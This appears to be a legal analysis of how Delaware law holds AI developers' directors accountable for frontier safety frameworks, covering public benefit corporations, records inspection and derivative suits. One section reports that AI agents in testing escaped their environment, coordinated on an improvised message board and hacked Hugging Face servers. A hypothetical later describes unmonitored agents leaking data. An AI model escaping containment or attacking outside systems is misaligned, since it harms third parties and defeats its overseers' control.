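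One of those limits is especially important in an oversight case: Section 145 lets the company pay a director's legal expenses in a derivative suit, but not a judgment or settlement. This is because any damages go to the company, so if it reimbursed the directors, it would be paying itself. If the court finds the director liable, the company needs the court's permission even to pay the expenses.

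Directors' and officers' insurance fills much of this gap, because Delaware allows a company to insure against liabilities that it could not indemnify itself. Policies typically exclude deliberate fraud and crime, but Irvin and colleagues note that the exclusion often applies only after an admission or a final judgment that nobody can appeal. Directors who settle can therefore usually keep their coverage, even if the evidence against them is strong.

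Suppose the directors who ignored their own framework face a claim for $600 million and have $150 million of insurance. The stockholder's lawyers know that the directors can't pay the difference, and the directors know that a finding of bad faith could leave them personally liable for a ruinous sum. The two sides might settle for $120 million, with the insurer paying all of it. The motion to dismiss is therefore very important, because a claim that may be worth little beforehand gives both sides strong reasons to settle if it survives.

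Insurance could become less reliable for AI developers. Irvin and colleagues, writing around 2023, found no standard exclusion for claims about a company's reliance on AI, but thought that insurers might not have had time to consider one. Insurers have since had a few years to do so. Meson reports that cyber insurers now ask about AI risks when companies renew their policies, and that the answers can affect price and coverage. If directors' insurers do the same, a well-run framework could make a policy cheaper, and a record of ignoring the framework could make coverage harder to get.

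### Was the Hugging Face break-in a red flag?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI describes the break-in as the most severe activity of its kind it has identified from its models.

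About two months earlier, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and other agents accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring alert led investigators to the same message board, but on-call staff decided not to stop the test. OpenAI later acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Two employees also emailed top executives months before the break-in with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times investigation republished by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time, according to a passage quoted in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging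 Face incident* (2026). AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that other staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in 2022.

It isn't publicly known whether any of these warnings reached the board before July. Published accounts describe them only among staff and executives. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has also served as a director, so a warning to him would have reached at least one board member. But according to a Chinese summary of the Times investigation, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), employees said the company's president and security chief made many of the daily security decisions and Altman was not closely involved. OpenAI's technical report may not settle the question either, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced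 Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticizes it for leaving out the reasoning of the employees involved.

How the employees raised their concerns may matter too. If the two employees were eligible to use the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires, and had used it, the directors should have heard about the problem in a quarterly report. An email to executives does not trigger that reporting requirement.

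Suppose the directors did know about the signals from May and June. Those signals were closely linked to the eventual harm, because agents were already communicating and reaching the internet without permission. It is less certain that they clearly indicated illegal conduct. Misbehavior inside a company's own test environment is usually legal, unlike breaking into someone else's computers, so the answer would depend largely on which outside systems the agents had accessed.

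The directors would also argue that they were dealing with a cybersecurity problem, which the court in SolarWinds treated as a business risk. OpenAI did at first see the break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later as a sign that its models were misaligned, meaning they pursued their tasks in ways the company did not want. A stockholder would reply that OpenAI's agents were the attackers this time, so the case was about the safety of its main product. That seems the better argument, but the stockholder would still have to show that the directors knew about the danger and chose to ignore it. Marcus thinks the board should be liable if it fails to replace management. But under current Delaware law, a board could keep the same executives and still have a good defense if it made a serious effort to fix the problem.

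The break-in is much more important as a warning. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*), and no director could now plausibly claim to be unaware that the company's agents might attack outsiders. If the directors did nothing and a similar attack followed, they would be in much the same position as Boeing's board after the first crash. But OpenAI paused some training, delayed Astra and expanded its monitoring. If the directors oversaw that work and kept records of it, a suit over a second attack might end as Boeing's door plug case did.

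Directors at Anthropic and Meta have the same problem as OpenAI's directors. Sabin notes that both companies disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Their directors have now been warned too, whether or not they have adopted a framework.

### Has anyone sued over a framework?

No stockholder appears to have filed an oversight suit over a frontier safety framework as of early December 2026. The break-in led to other lawsuits. A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026), and California sued in November (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). These suits seek to hold the company responsible, not to recover its losses from its directors.

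In the closest oversight suit, a stockholder accuses Alphabet's board of ignoring red flags that the company was misleading the public and unlawfully training its AI on creative works, images and voiceprints, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. The complaint, filed in a California federal court, relies on alleged violations of copyright and biometric privacy law and on the lawsuits that followed. This approach makes sense under Delaware law, because it is much easier for a plaintiff to point to an existing law and dozens of earlier complaints than to argue that the directors set a biological threshold too high.

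## What does public benefit corporation law add?

Public benefit corporation law lets directors put safety ahead of profit, but it rarely requires them to. Delaware created the form in 2013. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025, though Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025) notes that OpenAI's nonprofit still oversees the company.

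Ordinary corporate law applies to a public benefit corporation (PBC) except where the PBC rules differ. Its directors therefore still owe the oversight duty and still may not knowingly cause the company to break the law.

### The benefit in the charter

Under Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC is a for-profit company whose charter names at least one specific public benefit. The benefit can be almost any good effect, or reduction in a bad effect, on people other than the stockholders.

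Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity," according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity.

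Neither statement mentions catastrophic risk or a safety framework, and a director could cite either one to support almost any decision about a model. For example, a director could justify an early release because it might speed up medical discoveries, or a delay because it might prevent an attack. When Anthropic defended its weaker 2026 framework, its argument against pausing unilaterally was also about humanity's long-term benefit.

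Because a public benefit can be a reduction in harm, a developer's charter could name a narrower benefit, such as preventing mass-casualty attacks that use the company's models. Directors would then find it much harder to reconcile a higher biological threshold with the charter.

A company can also change the public benefit stated in its charter. Anthropic's 2021 charter gave this benefit as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026). Later versions replaced this with the long-term benefit of humanity.

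### Whose interests do ordinary directors serve?

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may help other people only as a way of benefiting stockholders. James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, tried to broaden this rule. He argued that Meta's directors had a duty to consider harm to the rest of the economy, because most stockholders own shares in many companies and lose money when Meta profits by causing such harm. He alleged, for example, that Meta had ignored its own research linking Instagram to teenagers' mental health problems because young users were vital to its revenue.

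In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster dismissed the suit. He held that directors serve stockholders as investors in that one company, not as owners of a diversified portfolio. He accepted that a factory can profit from pollution that harms its neighbors, but noted that lawmakers can ban or tax the pollution. He added that a company's charter could give its directors different duties.

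The ruling still allows an ordinary board to consider safety. A reply to it, *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), argues that a board with no duty to reduce harm to outsiders may still choose to do so. Laster himself cites an older case that allowed a charitable gift because the directors rationally believed it would promote the company's value. Alphabet's directors could similarly justify delaying a dangerous model, because a disaster would bring lawsuits and drive away customers.

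The PBC form matters more when a safety measure costs stockholders more than it can save them. Suppose that releasing a model now carries a 1% chance of an attack that does $200 billion of damage, of which the developer would bear $25 billion. A delay would remove that risk but cost $1 billion in profit. It would spare stockholders an expected loss of $250 million, while the expected loss avoided for everyone together would be $2 billion. Directors of an ordinary company who accepted these numbers would struggle to justify the delay, whereas directors of a PBC could consider all the damage, including the part that falls on others.

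### Three interests and a lenient test

Section 365(a) requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit. It doesn't assign them weights or give the public benefit priority.

Section 365(b) makes the balancing duty hard to enforce. Directors owe no duty under the PBC provisions to the people the company affects or to those who would enjoy the public benefit. If someone used a model to poison a city's water, the victims could not sue the directors for balancing badly, though they might have an ordinary negligence claim against the company. Only stockholders with large enough holdings can sue to enforce the balancing duty.

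Even those stockholders must overcome a test that is lenient toward directors. Section 365(b) treats a director as having satisfied their duties if the decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Lawyers call this a safe harbor because it protects directors who meet its conditions from liability. Greco and Guarnera (2026), two Delaware lawyers, write in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that it works like a business judgment rule written into the statute.

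Section 365(c) gives directors two further protections:

- **Stock ownership:** Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over the balancing, unless it would at an ordinary company. A director with $50 million of stock can therefore vote for an early release and still count as disinterested.
- **Damages:** If directors have no conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation and indemnification, unless the charter provides otherwise. Read literally, this covers even a deliberate failure. A company with an exculpation clause would therefore usually have no claim for damages against its directors for bad balancing.

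The second protection has been the default since 2020. Before then, a company had to write it into its charter. A developer that wants its directors to take the balance more seriously can still opt out, and its stockholders could then argue that knowingly failing to consider the public was bad faith.

### The first court decision

For 13 years, no Delaware court decided what the balancing duty required. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook issued the first decision on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*

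The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. In early 2025, MPower was about to breach a promise to its lenders to hold at least $17 million in cash. Two of those lenders, which already owned about 25% of its stock, offered new financing. In return, they would get the right to convert their existing loans into stock at far below the $15.50 share price in MPower's 2021 funding round. The conversion would raise their stake to nearly 85%.

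A committee of three independent directors hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for better offers and approved the deal. Holders of more than half the stock had objected and asked for a stockholder vote, but MPower never held one. Some of those stockholders sued the committee.

They relied on the Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 case, which requires directors who sell control of an ordinary company to seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because they could not pursue price alone and also balance three interests. He left open whether a court might examine such a sale more closely than other decisions, by asking whether the directors' balancing was reasonable.

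He didn't need to settle that question because the safe harbor protected the committee. The stockholders had conceded that its members were disinterested. Their argument that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal concerned only the stockholders' financial interest. Their complaint did not allege that the committee failed to inform itself about the other two interests.

Cook read the last part of the test, about ordinary and sound judgment, as a ban on waste. A company wastes its assets only if it gets essentially nothing in return for them, and MPower had received badly needed cash.

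The stockholders also argued that no balancing had taken place, since nothing showed that the committee had done any. Cook thought the burden was on the stockholders to supply facts suggesting that the directors had failed to balance. They had never asked to inspect the company's records.

The opinion leaves some doubt about what "informed" means. Cook reasoned that stockholders must plead facts about all three interests. If courts apply that strictly, a board that studied its revenue forecasts and never considered public safety could still count as informed, because a stockholder could not show that the board had neglected stockholders' financial interests. That would defeat much of the purpose of a balancing duty. A later judge could limit the reasoning to stockholders who complain only about price.

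Law firms read the ruling as favorable to boards. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that a disinterested, informed board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility." But this was one trial-court ruling about a cash-strapped lender, and the stockholders complained that they had lost money. Delaware courts have not yet decided a case about whether a board gave the public benefit too little weight.

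### Two votes on safety

Suppose a PBC's safety framework requires the company to protect its best models from theft by foreign governments before training a more capable one. The security work will take another eight months, and a rival is already training a similar model without doing that work. The directors read a forecast that waiting would cost $3 billion, an estimate of the risk of theft, and a memo on what a stolen model could do to the public. They also hear that the company will have less influence over industry standards if it falls behind. They vote five to two to amend the framework so that it requires protection only against criminal gangs.

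A court would probably uphold this vote. None of the directors has a conflict, they informed themselves about all three interests, and the company gets a lot in return for accepting the risk. Under the test, a judge can't reweigh the interests, even if a stockholder might reasonably think the directors gave too little weight to the public.

Six months later, the same board considers a finished model that would earn $1 billion over the next four months. The framework and the law both permit its release. But tests suggest that the safeguards would miss some attempts to make a dangerous virus, so the directors vote to wait until engineers improve them.

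This vote would probably stand too. The directors are again disinterested and informed, and the company gets safer products and a lower risk of lawsuits in return for the lost revenue. The directors could record in their minutes that the delay would never pay for itself. That admission could defeat the defense at an ordinary company, but Section 365(a) lets PBC directors weigh the interests of the people the delay protects.

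Suppose instead that the directors had relaxed the security requirement after seeing only the $3 billion forecast. If the judge did not read *Drakes Landing* strictly, a stockholder could argue that the directors were not informed about the public's interests. The stockholder would need company records to support this, and Section 365(c) would probably still rule out damages. The most realistic remedy would be an order blocking the change, which would help little if the company had already trained the model.

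The balancing duty therefore gives directors little reason to fear liability for voting to weaken a framework. But it reduces the legal risk of refusing, because directors no longer need to show that the refusal serves stockholders.

### A report every two years

Section 366 requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the objectives the board has set, the standards it has adopted for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success.

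The requirement that a public benefit corporation's directors adopt standards is the closest that Delaware law comes to requiring a board to adopt something like a safety framework. An AI developer's directors could make compliance with its framework one of those standards. The company would then have to report facts about its compliance, and executives who rewrote the framework would also be rewriting a standard the board had chosen.

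The directors can choose easier standards, though. An AI developer could measure its benefit to humanity by the number of hospitals using its models, without mentioning catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to publish the statement or hire an outside certifier unless its charter or bylaws require it.

At the rate Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, a single statement covering two years could also span many versions. SB 53's 30-day deadline for publishing material changes to a statutory framework gets information to the public much faster.

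### How a company leaves

A PBC can become an ordinary company by amending its charter. The board proposes the amendment, and by default the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it.

Before the 2020 amendments, Section 363 required a two-thirds vote for a company to stop being a public benefit corporation (PBC) or change its stated benefit. Becoming a PBC was also harder, because Delaware's original act gave stockholders appraisal rights, which let them have a court set a fair price for their shares instead of accepting the change. The 2020 amendments repealed these special rules, so a company with 100 million voting shares outstanding now needs just over 50 million votes to leave the form, down from about 67 million.

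Lower barriers to leaving probably encourage more companies to try the form, but they also make it a weaker promise. At Anthropic, the co-founders' company holds 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, so it could provide the majority needed to leave by itself unless the charter requires more. The directors would still have to propose the amendment.

Elon Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a form similar to a public benefit corporation, but the company gave up that status after about a year. As a benefit corporation, xAI was meant to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment." The Decoder reported that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report on its public impact.

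xAI dropped the status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. A year later, Fortune (2025) was still listing it among the AI companies that had chosen the form. Delaware's rules differ from Nevada's, but a private Delaware company with a few cooperative stockholders could leave just as quietly.

### Does the form matter more than this suggests?

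The strongest evidence that public benefit corporation (PBC) law adds something comes from sales of companies. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis on Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Gadinis argues that Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the company. *Drakes Landing* supports the view that a PBC's directors would have had a choice. The board of an AI developer organized as a PBC could therefore turn down the highest bidder because it expected that buyer to abandon the safety framework.

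Fried and Reiter think that directors and trustees with this much freedom could do too much for the mission as well as too little. They examine Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, where people whom investors did not choose can put a mission ahead of profit. In 2021, the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's decided to stop sales by its Israeli licensee, over the objections of its parent, Unilever. Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value in the dispute that followed. It then let the licensee keep selling the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

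OpenAI's directors tried to fire Sam Altman in 2023, and Fried and Reiter think concern for the mission was at least part of the reason. Altman returned, and all but one of the original directors left. Some of the most safety-minded researchers later left for ventures that could compete with OpenAI.

Both cases show that directors sometimes put a mission ahead of investors' financial interests. But neither board got its independence from PBC law. Unilever had agreed to the Ben & Jerry's arrangement when it bought the company, and OpenAI's directors ran a nonprofit. The cases suggest that who chooses the directors matters a great deal. If investors elect the whole board, its members may never use the freedom that Section 365 gives them.

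The PBC form may also influence directors through habit. Greco and Guarnera advise PBC boards to record in their minutes how they considered each of the three interests, and Akerman, another law firm, gives similar advice. A director who knows that the minutes need a passage on the people a model might harm is more likely to ask about them. But lawyers could reduce that passage to standard wording that nobody reads.

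Publicly traded PBCs offer little experience to judge by. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are publicly traded or plan to be. Ortutay's examples include the glasses seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, neither of which has to decide whether a product could contribute to thousands of deaths.

Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic's call in June 2026 for a way to slow or pause frontier AI development was a weak test, because a slowdown would also have preserved its lead, as the venture capital firm Variant points out. OpenAI's decision to delay parts of Astra was probably more expensive. But its framework already required stronger safeguards for a model that dangerous, so OpenAI might well have done the same without being a PBC.

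## What can stockholders of a privately held AI developer do?

A stockholder of a private AI developer can ask to inspect records of what the board did about a safety framework and, if the company has lost money, can try to sue the directors on the company's behalf. Few are likely to manage either. Delaware narrowed the right to inspect company records in 2025, many start-ups make employees waive that right, and stockholders may need to hold billions of dollars of stock to sue over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty.

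OpenAI is the most prominent privately held AI developer. In June 2026, it announced that it had filed confidentially to go public but had not decided when (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). It does not appear to have listed since. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which was due to list that same month (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*).

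Anthropic was private until November, which still matters because Delaware generally lets only people who owned stock at the time of the events bring a derivative suit. People who first bought shares in the public offering therefore can't bring one over the weaker framework that Anthropic adopted in February.

### Learning of a change

Suppose a private developer worth $500 billion has a framework that requires it to monitor every AI agent working on its own computer systems. On May 4, it changes the framework to require monitoring only a sample of them. An engineer who left the company in March still owns $5 million of its stock.

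If this is the framework that SB 53 requires, the company must publish the new text and its reasons for the change by June 3. If it is a voluntary document, the statute sets no deadline for publishing changes, and the engineer may have to rely on former colleagues or the press to learn of them.

Large investors usually learn more because they negotiate contractual rights to information, but they can lose these rights. Nurture Life, a private company that delivers meals for small children, used to send quarterly financial reports to its major investors. In November 2023, a business with the same owners as one of those investors began arbitration against Nurture Life. A month later, the company amended its investor agreement so that any investor that took legal action against it would lose its status as a major investor. It then stopped sending reports to the investor, which had put in about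 $4 million, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Peneff Holdings LLC v. Nurture Life, Inc* (2024).

### Demanding the records

Under Section 220 of the Delaware Code, any stockholder, even one with a single share, can inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, meaning a purpose reasonably related to their interest as a stockholder. The stockholder must make the demand in writing and under oath, and describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity. If the company refuses, or does not reply within five business days, the stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

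The engineer cannot get the records just by objecting to the new framework. The law firm Goodwin (2025) lists disagreement with a board's decision and mere curiosity among the improper purposes for requesting records.

Investigating wrongdoing is a proper purpose, but the stockholder needs some evidence that gives a court a "credible basis" to suspect it. Delaware courts describe this as the lowest possible burden of proof. The engineer could probably meet it with messages from February showing that hundreds of agents were already running unmonitored, because that would have violated the company's old framework and perhaps SB 53. Valuing one's shares is also a proper purpose, but a stockholder who gives that reason will mostly get financial statements.

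Small stockholders can easily get the procedure wrong. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Thomas Keesling v. World Class Health, Inc* (2026), Thomas Keesling, a former consultant to a private health care company, represented himself and made four demands. The first two failed because the company had not yet issued his shares, and the third because he had not made it under oath. The company told him it expected litigation to cost more than $300,000 and offered him $200,000 for his stock.

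Keesling's fourth demand, made in November 2025, partly succeeded, but the court's report came almost nine months later. In that time, an AI developer might change its framework several more times. Employees who hold only unexercised options have the same problem Keesling had at first, because they are not yet stockholders.

### What Delaware changed in 2025

Before 2025, Section 220 did not define "books and records." Courts generally applied the phrase to formal documents such as the charter, the bylaws and board minutes, but they could order a company to produce more. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder of Palantir, then a private company, seek emails and text messages. Blank Rome's *Delaware 'Books and Records' Law Is Keeping up with Tech* explains that the stockholder had to show the messages were necessary to the demand's purpose. This was easier to show if the company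 had run its affairs by email and kept few formal records.

In spring 2025, Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21, or SB 21, which gave the phrase a fixed definition. The new list includes the charter and bylaws, three years of financial statements, and questionnaires about directors' independence. The two items that matter most for a safety framework are:

- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of any action the board or a committee took
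- materials that the directors received "in connection with actions taken" by the board or a committee

A court can order the company to produce other records only in narrow circumstances. If the company has no board minutes, for example, the court can order it to produce their functional equivalent. To get other specific records, such as an executive's emails, the stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary and essential, which is hard to do without having read them.

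Stockholders challenged SB 21 under Delaware's constitution, and in Rutledge v. Clearway Energy (February 2026) the state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the provisions before it. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) explains that the ruling covered Sections 1 and 3 of the bill and concerned transactions in which insiders have a conflict of interest. The court did not decide whether the inspection rules, which are in Section 2, are valid. A 1940 Delaware decision would be an obstacle to challenging them, because it treated inspection as a common law right that a statute could take away.

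### What a board vote leaves behind

The amendments to Section 220 made board adoption of the framework more important to stockholders. When directors vote on a change to the framework, they create the kinds of records that the section now covers, but executives may change it without creating any such records.

| Record | If the directors voted on the change | If executives made the change alone |
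|---|---|---|
| Board minutes | Should record the vote, and may record questions and objections | May not mention the change |
| The memo or test results behind the change | Available if the directors received them for the vote | Usually unavailable |
| Executives' emails | Very hard to get | Very hard to get |

A framework that only requires executives to inform the board falls between these cases. The minutes would be available, but the slides might not be, because the directors took no action in connection with them. A stockholder could argue that deciding not to reverse the change was an action. That argument would be stronger if the directors had formally considered reversing it.

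Before 2025, a company that kept few formal records risked having to hand over its emails. That risk is now smaller. In Keesling's case, the magistrate ordered the company to produce any board records about the failed acquisition Keesling was investigating, or to certify that none existed, but refused to order it to produce emails and text messages.

A certificate that no records exist can still help a stockholder. In the Blue Bell case, the stockholder relied on board minutes that did not mention listeria. If the engineer's former company certified that its directors had no records about monitoring AI agents, a court might infer that the board had no system for overseeing a central risk. But the inference would be weak if the minutes showed that the directors regularly discussed safety and omitted only this amendment.

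OpenAI's structure could make its records harder to obtain, because its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Section 220 covers the records of the company whose stock a person owns and, with some limits, those of its subsidiaries, but not those of an organization that controls the company. A stockholder of the for-profit company therefore probably could not demand the committee's minutes unless the company's own directors had received them in connection with a decision. The Irish board's minutes might be easier to get, because they belong to a subsidiary.

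The quality of the minutes also matters. In *Operational AI Washing*, Coleman, King and Janvier (2026) compare two possible entries. One records only that the chief technology officer gave an update on AI and that the board took no action. The other records that directors asked about a backlog in testing models, requested written answers within 30 days and scheduled a follow-up. The first entry would give the directors little protection, while the second would be good evidence that they were doing their job.

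A company can also require the stockholder to agree that every document the company produces counts as part of any later complaint. If the engineer then quoted one damaging sentence, the judge could also consider the 20 pages of careful discussion around it.

### Agreements that waive inspection rights

Many start-ups have people give up their inspection rights in advance. *Bargaining Inequality* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) describes companies that require employees to waive their Section 220 rights before receiving stock options. The National Venture Capital Association has included a waiver in its model legal forms, which many start-ups use.

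Investors have more power than employees to refuse a waiver. Stradley Ronon's *Confidentiality Is Key in Stockholder Information Rights* reports that the firm does not typically see investors agree to the model waiver. Employees, the stockholders who know most about a developer's safety practices, may therefore be the most likely to have waived their right to see the board's records.

Delaware courts have long rejected charter provisions that limit stockholders' right to inspect company records. In 1968, for example, the Court of Chancery struck down a provision that reserved this right for holders of 25% of the shares. The courts have been less clear about whether stockholders can waive the right in a private agreement. In 2020, the Court of Chancery considered a waiver that a former employee of Juul, the e-cigarette company, had accepted with his stock options, but *Stealth Governance*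 (2022) notes that the court did not decide whether the waiver was valid.

Two later decisions favored stockholders. In one, Nurture Life, a magistrate held that an agreement giving inspection rights to major investors did not take away other stockholders' statutory rights. Any waiver would have to be clear, and the magistrate did not decide whether even a clear waiver would be enforceable.

Keesling had signed a clear waiver, under the heading "Waiver of Statutory Information Rights." In August 2026, the magistrate in his case still refused to enforce it because Keesling had not given up the right knowingly and voluntarily. He had no lawyer, had not negotiated the provision, and was unsure how much of the company he owned.

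Courts are more willing to enforce a waiver against someone who negotiated it. The Delaware Supreme Court (2021) held sophisticated investors with lawyers to their advance waiver of appraisal rights, which let stockholders have a court value their shares in a merger. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Bernstein v. MyJoVE Corporation* (2026), a former director lost the right to inspect records by signing a general release that the director had negotiated through a lawyer.

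Under this approach, an engineer who clicked through a standard option agreement would have a good chance of escaping the waiver, while a senior executive who hired a lawyer to negotiate a pay package might not. But Keesling's case is only one magistrate's report, and a court might think that an engineer with $5 million of stock understood the agreement better than Keesling did. An unenforceable waiver can still deter people who don't know they could challenge it.

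### Asking the board to sue

Suppose that in September, some unmonitored agents leak customers' data, and the company pays $300 million in compensation. The engineer wants the directors to repay that money.

The engineer could ask the board to sue. But a stockholder who asks concedes that the directors can consider the request impartially, and a court will then usually respect their refusal. Stockholders therefore almost always argue that asking would be futile.

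The Delaware Supreme Court set the current test in 2021, in United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg. Facebook had spent about $90 million on litigation over a plan, later dropped, to preserve Mark Zuckerberg's voting control, and a pension fund wanted the directors to repay the money. Under the test, a judge considers each director separately. At least half must be disqualified by personal gain, likely liability or close ties to someone with either. The pension fund lost, partly because an exculpation clause shielded Facebook's directors from liability for carelessness, so they did not face a substantial likelihood of liability on that claim.

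If the engineer's former company has seven directors, the engineer must disqualify four of them. If the board voted to relax the monitoring rule, the engineer could use the minutes and the memo to find out what happened. But the vote would also make the claim harder to win, because the business judgment rule would protect the decision if those records showed that the directors discussed the change in good faith.

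The engineer's best hope is evidence that at least four directors did nothing even though they knew in February that the company was breaking its old framework. Minutes could prove this if a safety official had warned the full board.

Anthropic also has seven directors. Stockholders elect three in a general vote, in which the co-founders' company holds a majority, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). A stockholder who argued that directors were too close to the founders might disqualify the first three but would still need a fourth. The Trust's majority therefore makes the board more independent but also makes it harder for a stockholder to sue. That is reasonable if the Trust's directors would sue executives who deserved it, but if those directors would not, stockholders would have little recourse.

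### Surviving dismissal and proving a loss

The engineer has to rely mostly on the inspected records to survive a motion to dismiss. If the case survives, the engineer can demand emails and question witnesses like any other litigant. The 2025 amendments expressly preserved that right, but their main effect is to make it harder for a case to get that far.

The engineer must then prove that the directors' misconduct caused the company's loss. Suppose the minutes show that the directors ignored the February warning. The company had changed its framework by the time of the leak in September, so the directors would argue that the earlier violation did not cause the leak. They might also argue that monitoring would have missed the leak anyway. The engineer could answer with tests showing that the monitoring system usually caught such behavior within minutes.

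Before September, there would have been almost nothing to recover. Apart from a possible fine, a weaker framework costs the company nothing until something goes wrong, and it may make the company money in the meantime. The engineer could ask a court to restore the old rule before anyone was harmed, but would still have to show that the directors had breached a duty by changing it.

The engineer would gain little even from winning the full amount. Any damages go to the company, of which the engineer owns 0.001%, so recovering the full $300 million would raise the value of those shares by about $3,000. The lawyers have a better reason to sue, because courts can award them fees from what the company recovers. But they need a stockholder to represent, and stockholders are harder to find at a private company than at one whose stock anyone can buy.

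### The 2% rule for public benefit corporations

The engineer might prefer to argue that the directors gave too little weight to public safety, but Section 367 of the Delaware Code blocks most small stockholders from making that claim. At a private public benefit corporation, the people suing to enforce the balancing duty must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they must own at least 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less, when they file suit.

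An earlier version, the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), applied the threshold to derivative suits. The current version covers any action to enforce the balancing duty, so a stockholder cannot avoid the threshold by suing on their own behalf.

Anthropic shows how much difference a listing makes. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026. At that price, a 2% stake was worth about $19.3 billion. Stockholders can combine their shares, but reaching 2% would have taken 965 employees with $20 million of stock each.

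When the stock began trading, the threshold fell to $2 million, which was roughly 24,100 shares at the $83 offer price and about 22,500 at the November 20 closing price of $88.91. The listing therefore cut the required stake, in dollar terms, by a factor of more than 9,000. OpenAI's stockholders still face the private threshold, about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation that Garfinkle gives.

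Some minimum stake makes sense, because otherwise a person could buy one share and sue whenever they disagreed with how the directors had balanced people's interests. For a start-up worth $50 million, 2% is $1 million, less than the threshold for a listed company. But the rule for private companies has no dollar limit, so the required stake becomes more expensive as the company's value rises. At the largest AI developers, almost nobody except a few huge investors can meet it.

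### Does an oversight claim escape the limit?

The 2% rule probably does not apply to an oversight claim. Section 367 covers actions "to enforce the balancing requirement," whereas an oversight claim enforces the duty of loyalty, which directors owe at every Delaware company. On a plain reading, the engineer could bring an oversight claim while owning far less than 2% of the shares.

The directors might reply that the claim was really about balancing. That reply would be fairly persuasive if the engineer mainly alleged that the directors neglected the public when they relaxed the monitoring rule. It would be weak if the engineer alleged a violation of SB 53, a warning that reached the directors, and the $300 million the company paid. A careful lawyer would therefore say little about the benefit of humanity, even if that was why the engineer wanted to sue.

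Section 367 does not mention inspection demands, so a small stockholder should still be able to ask for records. But a company might argue that a stockholder who cannot bring a balancing claim has no use for evidence of poor balancing. The engineer would do better to state that the demand's purpose is to investigate possible lawbreaking.

### Why few stockholders would sue

Stockholders with enough stock or information to sue over a weakened framework usually have reasons not to. Founders often run the company and may have proposed the change. At Anthropic, they can also influence the board through the general vote, so they have little need to sue.

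Employees may care a great deal about safety, and some know exactly which safeguards have weakened. But current employees would be suing the people who decide their pay and promotions. Much of their wealth may also be in stock they cannot easily sell, and they may expect its value to rise if the company releases models faster.

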